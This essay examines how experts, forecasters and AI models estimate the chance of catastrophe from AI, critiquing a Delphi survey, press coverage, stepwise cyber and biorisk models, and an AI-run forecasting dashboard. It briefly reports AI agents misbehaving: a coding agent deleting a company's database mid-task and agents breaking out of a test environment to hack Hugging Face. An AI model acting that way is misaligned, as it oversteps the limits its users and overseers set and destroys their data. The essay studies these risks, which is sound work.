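But they are not independent, so MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining them. The categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a bioweapon, the resulting epidemic would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some of the risks also cause others. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panel member thought lack of transparency was not much of a danger in itself, because the harm it leads to belongs under other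 headings.

If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would equal the highest single estimate, 21.5%. The published numbers are compatible with any overall chance from 21.5% to near certainty. More than half of the panel never rated the risk from dangerous capabilities, so 21.5% is a minimum only for people who accept the estimate of the group that did. The team could have asked every panel member for the overall chance of a catastrophe from AI, but did not do so.

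### What became of the dissenters

Before the October and November rounds, members saw histograms of the group's answers instead of a single average, so an expert who had assigned catastrophe zero probability could see whether others had too. Members could also read the anonymous comments in full or start with an AI-written summary.

Experts gave reasoned replies to some of the objections. According to the summary for misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's), some members thought AI has no real goals of its own. One expert quoted this and disagreed, arguing that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its checklist is pursuing a goal its user doesn't share, regardless of how that goal arose.

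It is much harder to find out whether such replies changed any estimates. None of the study's 14 supplementary files covers how answers changed between rounds. The published comments show that at least a few experts changed their answers and others refused to. An expert on competitive dynamics changed an answer after reading the comments and concluding that races between developers underlie some quite severe harms. An expert on environmental harm kept their second-round answer, arguing that well-governed companies would do only minor or moderate damage.

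In the later rounds, the team filled in each member's previous answers to save time. This probably reduced the pressure to conform, because keeping an estimate took no effort. It also makes an unchanged estimate hard to interpret, because the member may have read every objection or skipped them.

Of the 272 members, 58 (21%) missed at least one round. The published breakdown by region, employer and gender doesn't separate those who left from those who stayed. If the 58 would have averaged 5% on dangerous capabilities and the rest averaged 21.5%, the combined figure would be 18%. Dropout on this scale could therefore shift the results by a few points but couldn't account for most of the 21.5%.

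The researchers counted a consensus on who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them only if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median. They did not apply this test to severity, because members had given distributions instead of single ratings. This was reasonable, and it spared dissenters the pressure to conform. But the headline results for catastrophe are means, which don't show how much the members disagreed.

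The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% indicates how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how much individual answers varied. For 120 people, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. Answers with a mean of 21.5% couldn't be that spread out if they all fell between 0% and 50%, so some experts must have thought catastrophe more likely than not, while many others were probably well below the mean. The median and the share of experts who gave catastrophe a 0% chance would have been useful.

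The published comments can't fill this gap. The team chose three to five for each risk and preferred those that reflected a pattern across several experts, so an objection raised by only one expert was less likely to appear. It also removed the labels linking comments by the same person. Readers can match a reason to a number only when an expert mentioned both in the same comment, as one did in giving governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe.

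The researchers acknowledge that panel members "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes, and say the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them. They suggest adversarial collaboration might do better, though the 2023 attempt resolved very little.

### Why the estimates are so high

The researchers attribute the difference between their results and those of other panels mainly to their threshold, which was much easier to reach. The 2022 tournament's forecasts for AI by 2030, which ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, were for events that kill at least 800 times as many people as this study's threshold required. They also say that their results are within a factor of ten of those on public forecasting sites. That is a loose standard, because both 2.2% and 21.5% would meet it. The forecasting question they cite is also about a different threshold, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion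 loss.

The dollar threshold probably matters even more than the death threshold. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work to AI, their losses would reach $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing.

Some members also seem to have added up losses over the five years. Three of the published comments, which may all be from one person, put the catastrophic level at $20 billion a year, presumably because that comes to $100 billion by 2030. One says that losses from AI-enabled scams already exceed this level, and another says the same of AI-related cyberattacks. Anyone who read the scale this way thought the catastrophe was already under way when the survey opened. LEAP's experts implied a probability of about 16% by 2031 for a single event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.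 That is fairly close to the Delphi figures for individual risks and far above the 0.3% for mass death.

The third route, comparable intangible harm, is the hardest to assess. An expert on disinformation judged the risk mainly by its effect on elections and thought the potential for damage "overwhelmingly high". The researchers accept that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as 100 million deaths instead of one million.

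All this weakens a comparison by Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech. In MIT Sloan's press release, he says that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as "intolerable". He would be right about a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the experts gave one figure for all ten kinds of harm together, so nobody knows how much of their 10% was about deaths.

Self-selection is the other likely reason for the high estimates, as the researchers acknowledge. Letting members rate only their own fields made it worse, because a computer scientist who thinks misaligned AI is science fiction is unlikely to claim expertise in it. The design would leave that opinion out of the estimate. A few sceptics still took part, including one who doubted that today's AI tools can form goals of their own.

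A rough calculation suggests that self-selection can't explain the whole gap between the study's estimates and the tournament's forecasts. Suppose the 163 people who accepted a tracked invitation gave an average of 21.5% on dangerous capabilities, and the 663 who didn't accept would all have said zero. The mean for everyone invited would be 4.2%, still 12 times the tournament's highest forecast for 2030. This calculation leaves out members who joined by other routes, who may have been the most worried. The team could check this by comparing those members' answers with the answers of the people it invited.

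The researchers defend their choice of specialists over proven forecasters by saying that generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This is a better defence of the ranking than of the percentages, since knowing how AI systems fail doesn't make someone good at estimating probabilities. The ranking also has a weakness, because different groups of people rated different risks. For example, environmental harm ties for first place once mitigations are in force, based on ratings from the 34 members who said it was one of their fields.

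Only one question covered all the risks and went to all the members. It asked each member for their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of members. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although estimates by specialists in that risk had placed it twentieth for severity.

### How the definition shrank in the news

News reports tended to mention the million deaths in the definition of catastrophe but omit the $100 billion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions", and gives the full definition further down. Its title is also wrong, because the five risks are those with the highest average severity. At least two other risks, misaligned AI (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%), had a higher chance of catastrophe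 than false information, which is one of the five.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) drew on the Axios report. It gives the definition in a subheading but omits the monetary part from its first sentence. Its headline says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which presents an average probability of 21.5% as a share of the people asked. Coincidentally, 21.6% of the experts named dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns in answer to a different question.

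CFO Dive kept the $100 billion figure but merged the separate risks into a single 10% chance of catastrophe from "rogue or weaponized" AI. For the risks that best fit that description, the experts' estimates ranged from 17% to 21.5%. The researchers may have merged the risks first. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), co-author Michael Noetel describes the result as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. That is correct as a minimum, but readers could easily mistake it for an overall estimate, which the panel did not give.

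Burnham's article, published by MIT's own business school, loosened the definition in another way by including "the potential for" more than a million deaths among catastrophic outcomes. International Business Times repeated the phrase. Under that wording a near miss would count, whereas the experts' scale required the deaths to happen.

Two trade publications were more careful. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* opens with a "very real risk" of international catastrophe, but the next sentence defines catastrophe by the deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy or privacy. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* also included the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, which most of the other reports left out.

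## Risk models built from many small estimates, and AI systems as panel members

Each percentage in the Delphi study covered ten kinds of harm, so nobody can tell which chain of events the experts had in mind. Risk modellers avoid this problem by describing one chain of events, asking experts about each link and calculating the overall risk from their answers. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, and in 2025 several groups tried it on AI-assisted cyberattacks and epidemics. The method requires far more estimates than a survey, so some of these researchers now ask AI systems to supply them.

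### Multiplying the parts

In an invented example, twenty criminal groups each attempt a type of attack on companies five times a year. To succeed, they must complete four steps. Experts put the chances of completing them at 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming that the previous step worked. A successful attack costs the victim $50 million.

chance that an attack succeeds: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%

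expected damage: 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $50 million = $100 million a year

Suppose AI raises each of these seven inputs by half. No single change looks dramatic (the last step goes from 20% to 30%), but together they multiply the total by 1.5⁷, or about 17, to $1.7 billion a year.

Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts overestimate every input by half, their total is 17 times too high. If each input is equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, the errors mostly cancel. The total is off by a factor of only 1.5 more than half the time, and a 17-fold error in either direction happens about once in 64 tries. If the panel's members all exaggerate what AI can do, or all underrate it, their errors don't cancel this way.

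Each chance assumes the previous step has worked, and this assumption can greatly change the result. Suppose half of the groups are skilled and complete any step 90% of the time, while the other half complete it 10% of the time. The average chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying that across four steps gives 6%. The true chance of completing all four is 33%, because a group that gets through the first step is probably skilled and will probably get through the rest.

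The total also leaves out whatever the modeller didn't think of. If there are two other ways to carry out the attack, each with a 1% chance of working, and the groups can try all three, the chance of success is nearly 4% and the expected damage almost doubles. Leaving out a route always makes the total too low, because it gives that route a probability of zero, while leaving out an obstacle, such as a bank that freezes the payment, makes the total too high.

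### From a capability test to a damage estimate

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, a team led by the AI risk management research group SaferAI, published a six-step method of this kind. They begin by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 possible combinations, and keep a handful that are realistic and that AI is likely to affect. They then break each of these scenarios into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the steps of the attack and the damage from a successful attack.

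The third step is to estimate all of these for a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help, using crime statistics and past cases, and to have a specialist check the results. The team tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring about gross errors, but the test involved only one person, and subtle mistakes would be harder to spot.

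Next, the team chooses a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, for each part of the model. One is Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. Experts then use the IDEA protocol to estimate how each part would change if attackers had an AI that could reliably solve puzzles up to a given difficulty but usually failed at harder ones. Once they have done this for about five levels of difficulty, anyone can use a new AI system's test score to look up its estimated risk, without reconvening the panel.

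In the last step, a computer runs the model many times. For each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a spread of possible annual damage. The average of that spread equals the arithmetic mean of the experts' totals, so the expert with the highest total has the most influence on it, just as the member at 50% did on the invented panel.

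The aim is to make statements such as "if an AI system scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year." A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit. US aviation authorities, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, most of which push their total down. They set the probability of routes outside the model to zero. They expect their method to understate the total where rare, enormous losses make up much of it. They also treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that usually works. But the models also leave out any improvement in defences after a wave of attacks, which pushes the total up.

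### What the cybersecurity experts estimated

The team had first tested the elicitation on one step of a single attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told cybersecurity experts that criminals have a 25% chance of completing this step without AI. With the AI systems of early 2025, the experts put the chance at 30% to 35%. With a system that could solve the hardest puzzles in the benchmark, they put it at 40% to 65%.

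This was a very small exercise. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question, in a two-hour online workshop that allowed 15 minutes for each level of difficulty. The team then dropped two people's answers because later conversations showed that they had misread the question. Dropping answers after seeing them has the same risk as choosing any trimming rule late, but the paper prints everyone's estimates, so readers can add the dropped ones back. Telling everyone to start from 25% probably made the answers more similar.

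The full study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), came out in December. It presents nine models, with attackers ranging from amateurs to state agencies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A single model required about 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons, and then a second round after a discussion led by superforecasters. The team could not ask for more, so the human estimates cover only one model, an attack on small businesses.

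The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they would do, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. A panel can therefore largely agree on whether an attack would work and still disagree enormously about the total harm.

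The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's, as they might if disagreement made them less sure. The correlation averaged 0.38, but it was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. An outlier can be right, but someone who disagrees with eight colleagues and still gives a narrow range is claiming to be fairly sure that all eight are wrong, and ought to explain why in the written reasons. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value.

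### Epidemics, with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute applied conditional forecasts to biological risk in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to the announcement, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people.

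The median expert put this at 0.3% a year. If AI reached certain test results, such as matching teams of experts at solving problems in a virology laboratory, the estimate rose to 1.5%. At a constant annual rate, that increase would raise the chance over ten years from 3% to 14%. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which a health ministry could compare with the cost of preventing them.

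The experts then estimated the effect of two safeguards. One would require developers of the most advanced models to keep them closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to protect them against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous help. Under the other, major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. They thought both safeguards together would bring the risk back close to its original level, even if AI let half of non-experts carry out a difficult laboratory task.

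That result is much more hopeful than the Delphi panel's, whose members expected cost-effective measures to remove less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities. The two don't really conflict, because the biology experts considered specific rules and assumed they were in force. Their estimate doesn't account for how likely governments are to adopt the rules or how well companies would follow them.

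The headline figures are the experts' medians, so they don't show whether superforecasters and specialists agreed more closely on this question than they do on extinction. There are reasons to expect closer agreement. The harm is 8,000 times smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, there have been real epidemics and laboratory accidents to study, and the question covers only the next few years. When LEAP asked about a similarly modest threshold, 50 deaths or $100 billion, its superforecasters and experts were within eight percentage points of each other. If the gap were instead eightfold, as in the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' estimate would be about 0.2% in a world with highly capable AI, below the specialists' estimate for a world without it.

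*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a simple explicit model for the same problem. The model assumes a rise in the number of science graduates who could carry out the laboratory work, then converts it into a yearly probability using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. Someone who thinks terrorists rarely have the patience for laboratory work can lower the relevant input and recalculate, whereas they could only reject a single headline probability outright.

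### Whether to multiply at all

SaferAI summarised its project in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, where a commenter doubted that multiplying the estimates was worthwhile. The commenter suggested describing the AI system to the experts and asking how much damage they expect in a year, because they would then account for things the model leaves out. For example, attacks might become much more frequent if one proved profitable, or companies might spend heavily on defence once they started losing money.

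SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and often misread even those. If asked one broad question, experts might each imagine a different scenario without realising it. SaferAI cited a textbook that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. But it conceded that any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions might be lost when the answers are multiplied together. It hadn't compared the two approaches because it lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

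I think the commenter's best point was that experts who agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together. If the organiser has already decided how the parts fit together, the model can make a panel look far more united than it is. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 had this sort of dispute, since one side multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction and the other multiplied the probabilities of the safeguards needed for survival.

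In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked a small group of respondents to estimate the overall risk. When the respondents assumed that AI gives a quarter of moderately skilled attackers an ability that only the best have now, their median probability of a worm attack doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their estimates of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. They disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would help most. A model broken into steps might have helped to sort out that disagreement.

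The nuclear precedent supports both critics and defenders of these models. The first large study to calculate reactor risk step by step, in 1975, drew fierce criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected part of it four years later. But the model was useful for finding weak points before anyone trusted its estimate of the total risk. The study found that small faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with small faults.

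Engineers could also list most of the ways a reactor fails. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. They think AI differs from reactors in this respect, because AI systems do many kinds of work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is. SaferAI itself is taking a more qualitative approach to the loss of human control over AI, the route to extinction that panels argue about most. So for now, the stepwise models cover the dangers on which sceptics and pessimists already disagreed least.

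### AI models as estimators

The SaferAI team had difficulty finding nine experts for one risk model, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, for the other eight. Claude answered each question five times, each time as a specialist with a different background, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team compared Claude's estimates with the human panel's on the one risk model that both had completed.

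The AI's estimates of total risk can differ greatly from the human experts' even when most of the inputs agree closely. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Three quantities are multiplied together in each total, so if the AI's estimates of all three were 70% lower, the humans' total would be about 37 times the AI's. In some cases, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's.

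The AI's estimates also sometimes fell when they should have risen. In two of the nine models, AI at the level of October 2025 seemed to reduce the damage from attacks. Murray and colleagues put this down partly to the AI panellists' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to how they drew their ranges. The study turns each range for a quantity into an average with this formula:

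average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

A best guess of 10 with a range of 1 to 100 gives an average of 23.5. The same best guess with a range of 5 to 15 gives an average of 10. An estimator that replaces a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetric one can therefore cut the expected harm by more than half without changing its best guess. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

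Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*, which gives AI models every role in a Delphi study, including facilitator. Since nobody can check estimates of unobservable risks, they looked for similar questions with known answers. They took published results for how often various AI systems succeeded at three sets of hacking tasks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel of five artificial experts to estimate it from the rest.

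Estimates from the two leading models the researchers used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, where 1 would be a perfect match. The estimates were off by about five percentage points on average, whereas guessing the average of the other results would have been off by 12 to 20. When the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tasks, most of this accuracy disappeared, and the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets. The panellists' estimates evidently drew on prior information about the systems, not just on patterns in the numbers.

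This is good evidence that AI models can estimate how well other AI systems do on tests, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate risk. The panellists answered only once, without the discussion and revision that make a study Delphi. On one set of tasks, the 0.97 correlation came largely from knowing that some types of task are harder than others, and within each type the correlation was 0.71. On another set, the panel's biggest error came when the hidden system was better than any the panel had been shown, and a catastrophe that has never happened is even further outside the known range. The panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks, so they appear to be overconfident, as people often are.

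Lorenz and Fritz also used AI panels to repeat three human studies, SaferAI's two and the ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues. The AI panels agreed with the human ones on most questions. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended quantities, where the humans were also least certain. One persistent gap in the cyberattack study came from an ambiguous question, and it closed when the researchers reworded the question for the AI panel. An AI panel can easily repeat an exercise in this way, but the researchers reworded the question after seeing the gap, and the human experts never answered the new version.

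Another problem with the ice-sheet comparison is that the human study came out in 2019, so the models could have learned its results in training. Lorenz and Fritz think this is unlikely to matter because the projections run to 2300, far beyond anything a model could have memorised. But a model could have memorised the experts' estimates of sea level in 2300, even though the actual level is still unknown.

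The members of an AI panel never drop out or leave a question blank, and they face no social pressure from colleagues. But when one model plays all five members, they share the same training, so if they all answer near zero, or all answer high, that is closer to one opinion than to five. SaferAI found that the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did. In early trials, a second round hardly changed the quality of the simulated experts' answers.

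### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began putting the catastrophe questions themselves to AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a public dashboard that updates every week and shows the unweighted median of four models' probabilities. The four are the models with the highest scores on an index of general ability, with no more than one from each family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads what it finds and gives its probabilities with a short explanation.

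On 10 September, the models' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The risk evidently rises quickly in these forecasts, because the first two figures imply that the average yearly risk between the end of the first year and the end of 2030 is about 14 times the risk in the first year.

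The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the lowest estimate for 2050 was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median was 6%, so Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro must both have given estimates between about 4.5% and 7.5%. If Opus 5 had answered 0.001%, the dashboard would still have shown 6%. The arithmetic mean of the four estimates is about 5.3%.

The four models' estimates are also not fully independent, since two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Both companies have an obvious interest in how dangerous people think AI is, though it isn't clear whether that would raise or lower the estimates. The estimates don't seem to simply reflect a company position, since those from Anthropic's two models differed about threefold or more.

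The dashboard also has each model forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, then estimate the risk if progress is faster than forecast. When the models assumed capability at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. An increase of that size would raise the median estimate from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

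Other parts of the dashboard cover financial damage as well as deaths. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, so anyone quoting those forecasts as forecasts of deaths alone would repeat the mistake newspapers made with the Delphi study.

### Whether skill at short questions carries over

The Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's standard set of forecasting questions. The result shows that AI models are at least as good a source as most people for questions that resolve within months, but it is weaker support for an estimate of a 0.47% chance of mass death.

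A good score on ordinary questions is little evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities. If a forecaster gives each of 100 unlikely, unrelated events a 0.5% chance and none of them happens, the forecaster looks well calibrated. But if the true chance of each was 2%, four times the estimate, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing none.

Also, nobody has been able to show that superforecasters are good at estimating extinction risk, so matching them doesn't show that the models are. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who were inaccurate. If we can't use that accuracy to decide which humans to believe about extinction, it is hard to see why it would be a reason to believe an AI model.

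Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier the Institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. The models have improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to at the Institute thought they were still behind the best superforecasters. That makes the 1.42 one of the less trustworthy numbers on the dashboard. The Institute is now testing models on a computer strategy game, where researchers can replay the same position many times and count how often each outcome follows from a single change.

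Alexander's other worry is that AI progress seems unusually hard to forecast, and that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. One of the article's examples is the 5% chance they gave, in the summer of 2026, that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. Models with forecasts of AI progress that are too slow will probably underestimate the dangers from fast progress, but they could just as easily overestimate how dangerous a given level of ability is.

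### Whether the models repeat what people have written

AI models learn from human writing, and the dashboard's models search the web before they answer. A model that looks up the probability of an AI catastrophe will find the panels and surveys, and may simply adopt their figures. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models argued over a risk estimate. One started from "expert surveys showing 5-10% medians", called 10% too optimistic and argued for 25%.

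The dashboard's models may have copied earlier expert estimates. Their figures of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave for the same three dates in the 2022 tournament, and well above the 0.3%, 2% and 5% from LEAP's experts in 2026. But the match may be a coincidence, and models that copied would presumably have used the newer survey. They might also have drawn on the same arguments that convinced the 2022 experts, which would be a legitimate reason for similar numbers.

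The difference matters when combining human and AI forecasts, because averaging them counts the same experts twice if the models got their estimates from the surveys. It also matters to someone who rejects the experts' figures, since a model's estimate of 6% shouldn't change their mind if it merely repeats those figures.

Researchers could test whether the models' forecasts depend on published estimates by blocking every page that gives a probability of AI catastrophe and leaving the rest of the web open, much as Lorenz and Fritz removed evidence from their hacking tasks. Blocking pages wouldn't remove what the models absorbed in training, so the researchers could also ask about events for which nobody has published an estimate. They could also repeat the experiment that moved the public's median from 2% to one in 30 million, by asking each model for a percentage and then for odds. That would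 take an afternoon with four AI models, compared with months of recruiting for human experts.

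## The argument that these probabilities should not inform policy

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about superintelligent AI. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," Coxon wrote in a post that Scribner quotes. Hubinger then gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. According to Maxwell, Hubinger also thought current risks were low, and the 10% applied to a future without proper safeguards. That would make the estimate conditional, so someone who expects good safeguards could accept it and still put the overall chance much lower.

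The next day Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (quoted in the economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)*, 2026). According to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he added that it would be silly to say only 1%, though the same report credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. These remarks can be reconciled, since you can be sure that a stranger is over 30 without being able to guess their age. But Hinton then needs an argument for the lower limit, and saying that nobody knows how to estimate the risk doesn't provide one.

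A week later Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, called the 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), she contrasts it with the chance of rain, which forecasters base on physics and centuries of records. She argues that averaging many experts' estimates doesn't help, because if the estimates are baseless, so is their average. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, which may be true but has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Her example is a scam that used faked videos of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

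In attacking Hubinger's estimate, Shendruk also changed "within the next decade" to "by 2030". At a constant yearly risk, a 10% chance over ten years implies about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so her version more than doubles the risk for that period.

Harford focuses more on the purpose of a forecast than on its accuracy. People use predictions to make small talk, get attention, build a reputation and sometimes make better decisions. Even an accurate forecast can fail to improve decisions. He retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of an AI catastrophe was exactly 5% would still not know whether to protect power grids, biology laboratories or the AI companies' own computers.

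Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called extinction predictions irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026) quotes him calling them "hurtful". Hinton responded in October in an interview with the *Guardian*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not predicting that it would. He said you wouldn't get in a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of overturning. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists that week in calling for a global body to contain AI.

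Hinton's car example depends on the number, because people would refuse to get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning but routinely get into cars with a one-in-a-million chance. He therefore can't make this argument without claiming to estimate the risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

Shendruk takes much of her argument from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024. Their case has six steps:

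1. A government should limit people's freedom only for reasons it can explain to them, and a probability alone is not a reason.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability in three ways: from past cases, from a reliable theory, or from a record of good judgement.
3. No past cases are similar enough to human extinction by AI.
4. No theory of AI progress and governance is reliable enough to calculate from.
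5. Nobody can show that a forecaster is good at judging events this rare and this unusual.
6. So governments should not base policy on these estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, but they object to governments acting on estimates of catastrophic AI risk. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, therefore misses their objection when it accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief.

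### Events without precedent

An estimate's reference class is the set of past cases it is based on. Car insurers use accidents among similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that choosing a different reference class might change the insurers' estimate by 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. These cases provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

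The usual reply is that governments already have to act on rough judgements about things that have never happened. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of disaster without large statistical trials to support them. Officials can't wait for better numbers when doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison is only partly fair, because the engineers had seen damaged seals from earlier flights. Hinton's example of AI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face is closer to that kind of evidence.

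An official who refuses to name a probability may still act as if there were one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $8 billion and prevent one in ten of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise kill 800 million people. If the government values a life at $1 million, which is low for a rich country, the rule is worth its cost when the chance of such a catastrophe is above:

$8 billion ÷ (0.1 × 800 million × $1 million) = 0.01%

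Anyone who rejects the rule because it costs too much is assuming that the chance is below one in 10,000, which is 500 times lower than the LEAP experts' median for 2100. But an official might reject the rule for other reasons. The "one in ten" figure is also a guess, and some people think a government needs more than a favourable calculation before it restricts what companies may build.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also point out that the calculation needs little evidence, because with 800 million lives at stake, almost any probability anyone is likely to name satisfies the rule. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who dispute those probabilities.

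### Nothing to calculate from

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroid risk as their example of a good estimate. Astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts, and because frequency falls with size in a regular way, they can work out how often large ones happen. Physicists use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control at all.

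The stepwise models of cyberattacks and epidemics provide some of the missing theory, but they provide the least for loss of control, so this premise mostly holds.

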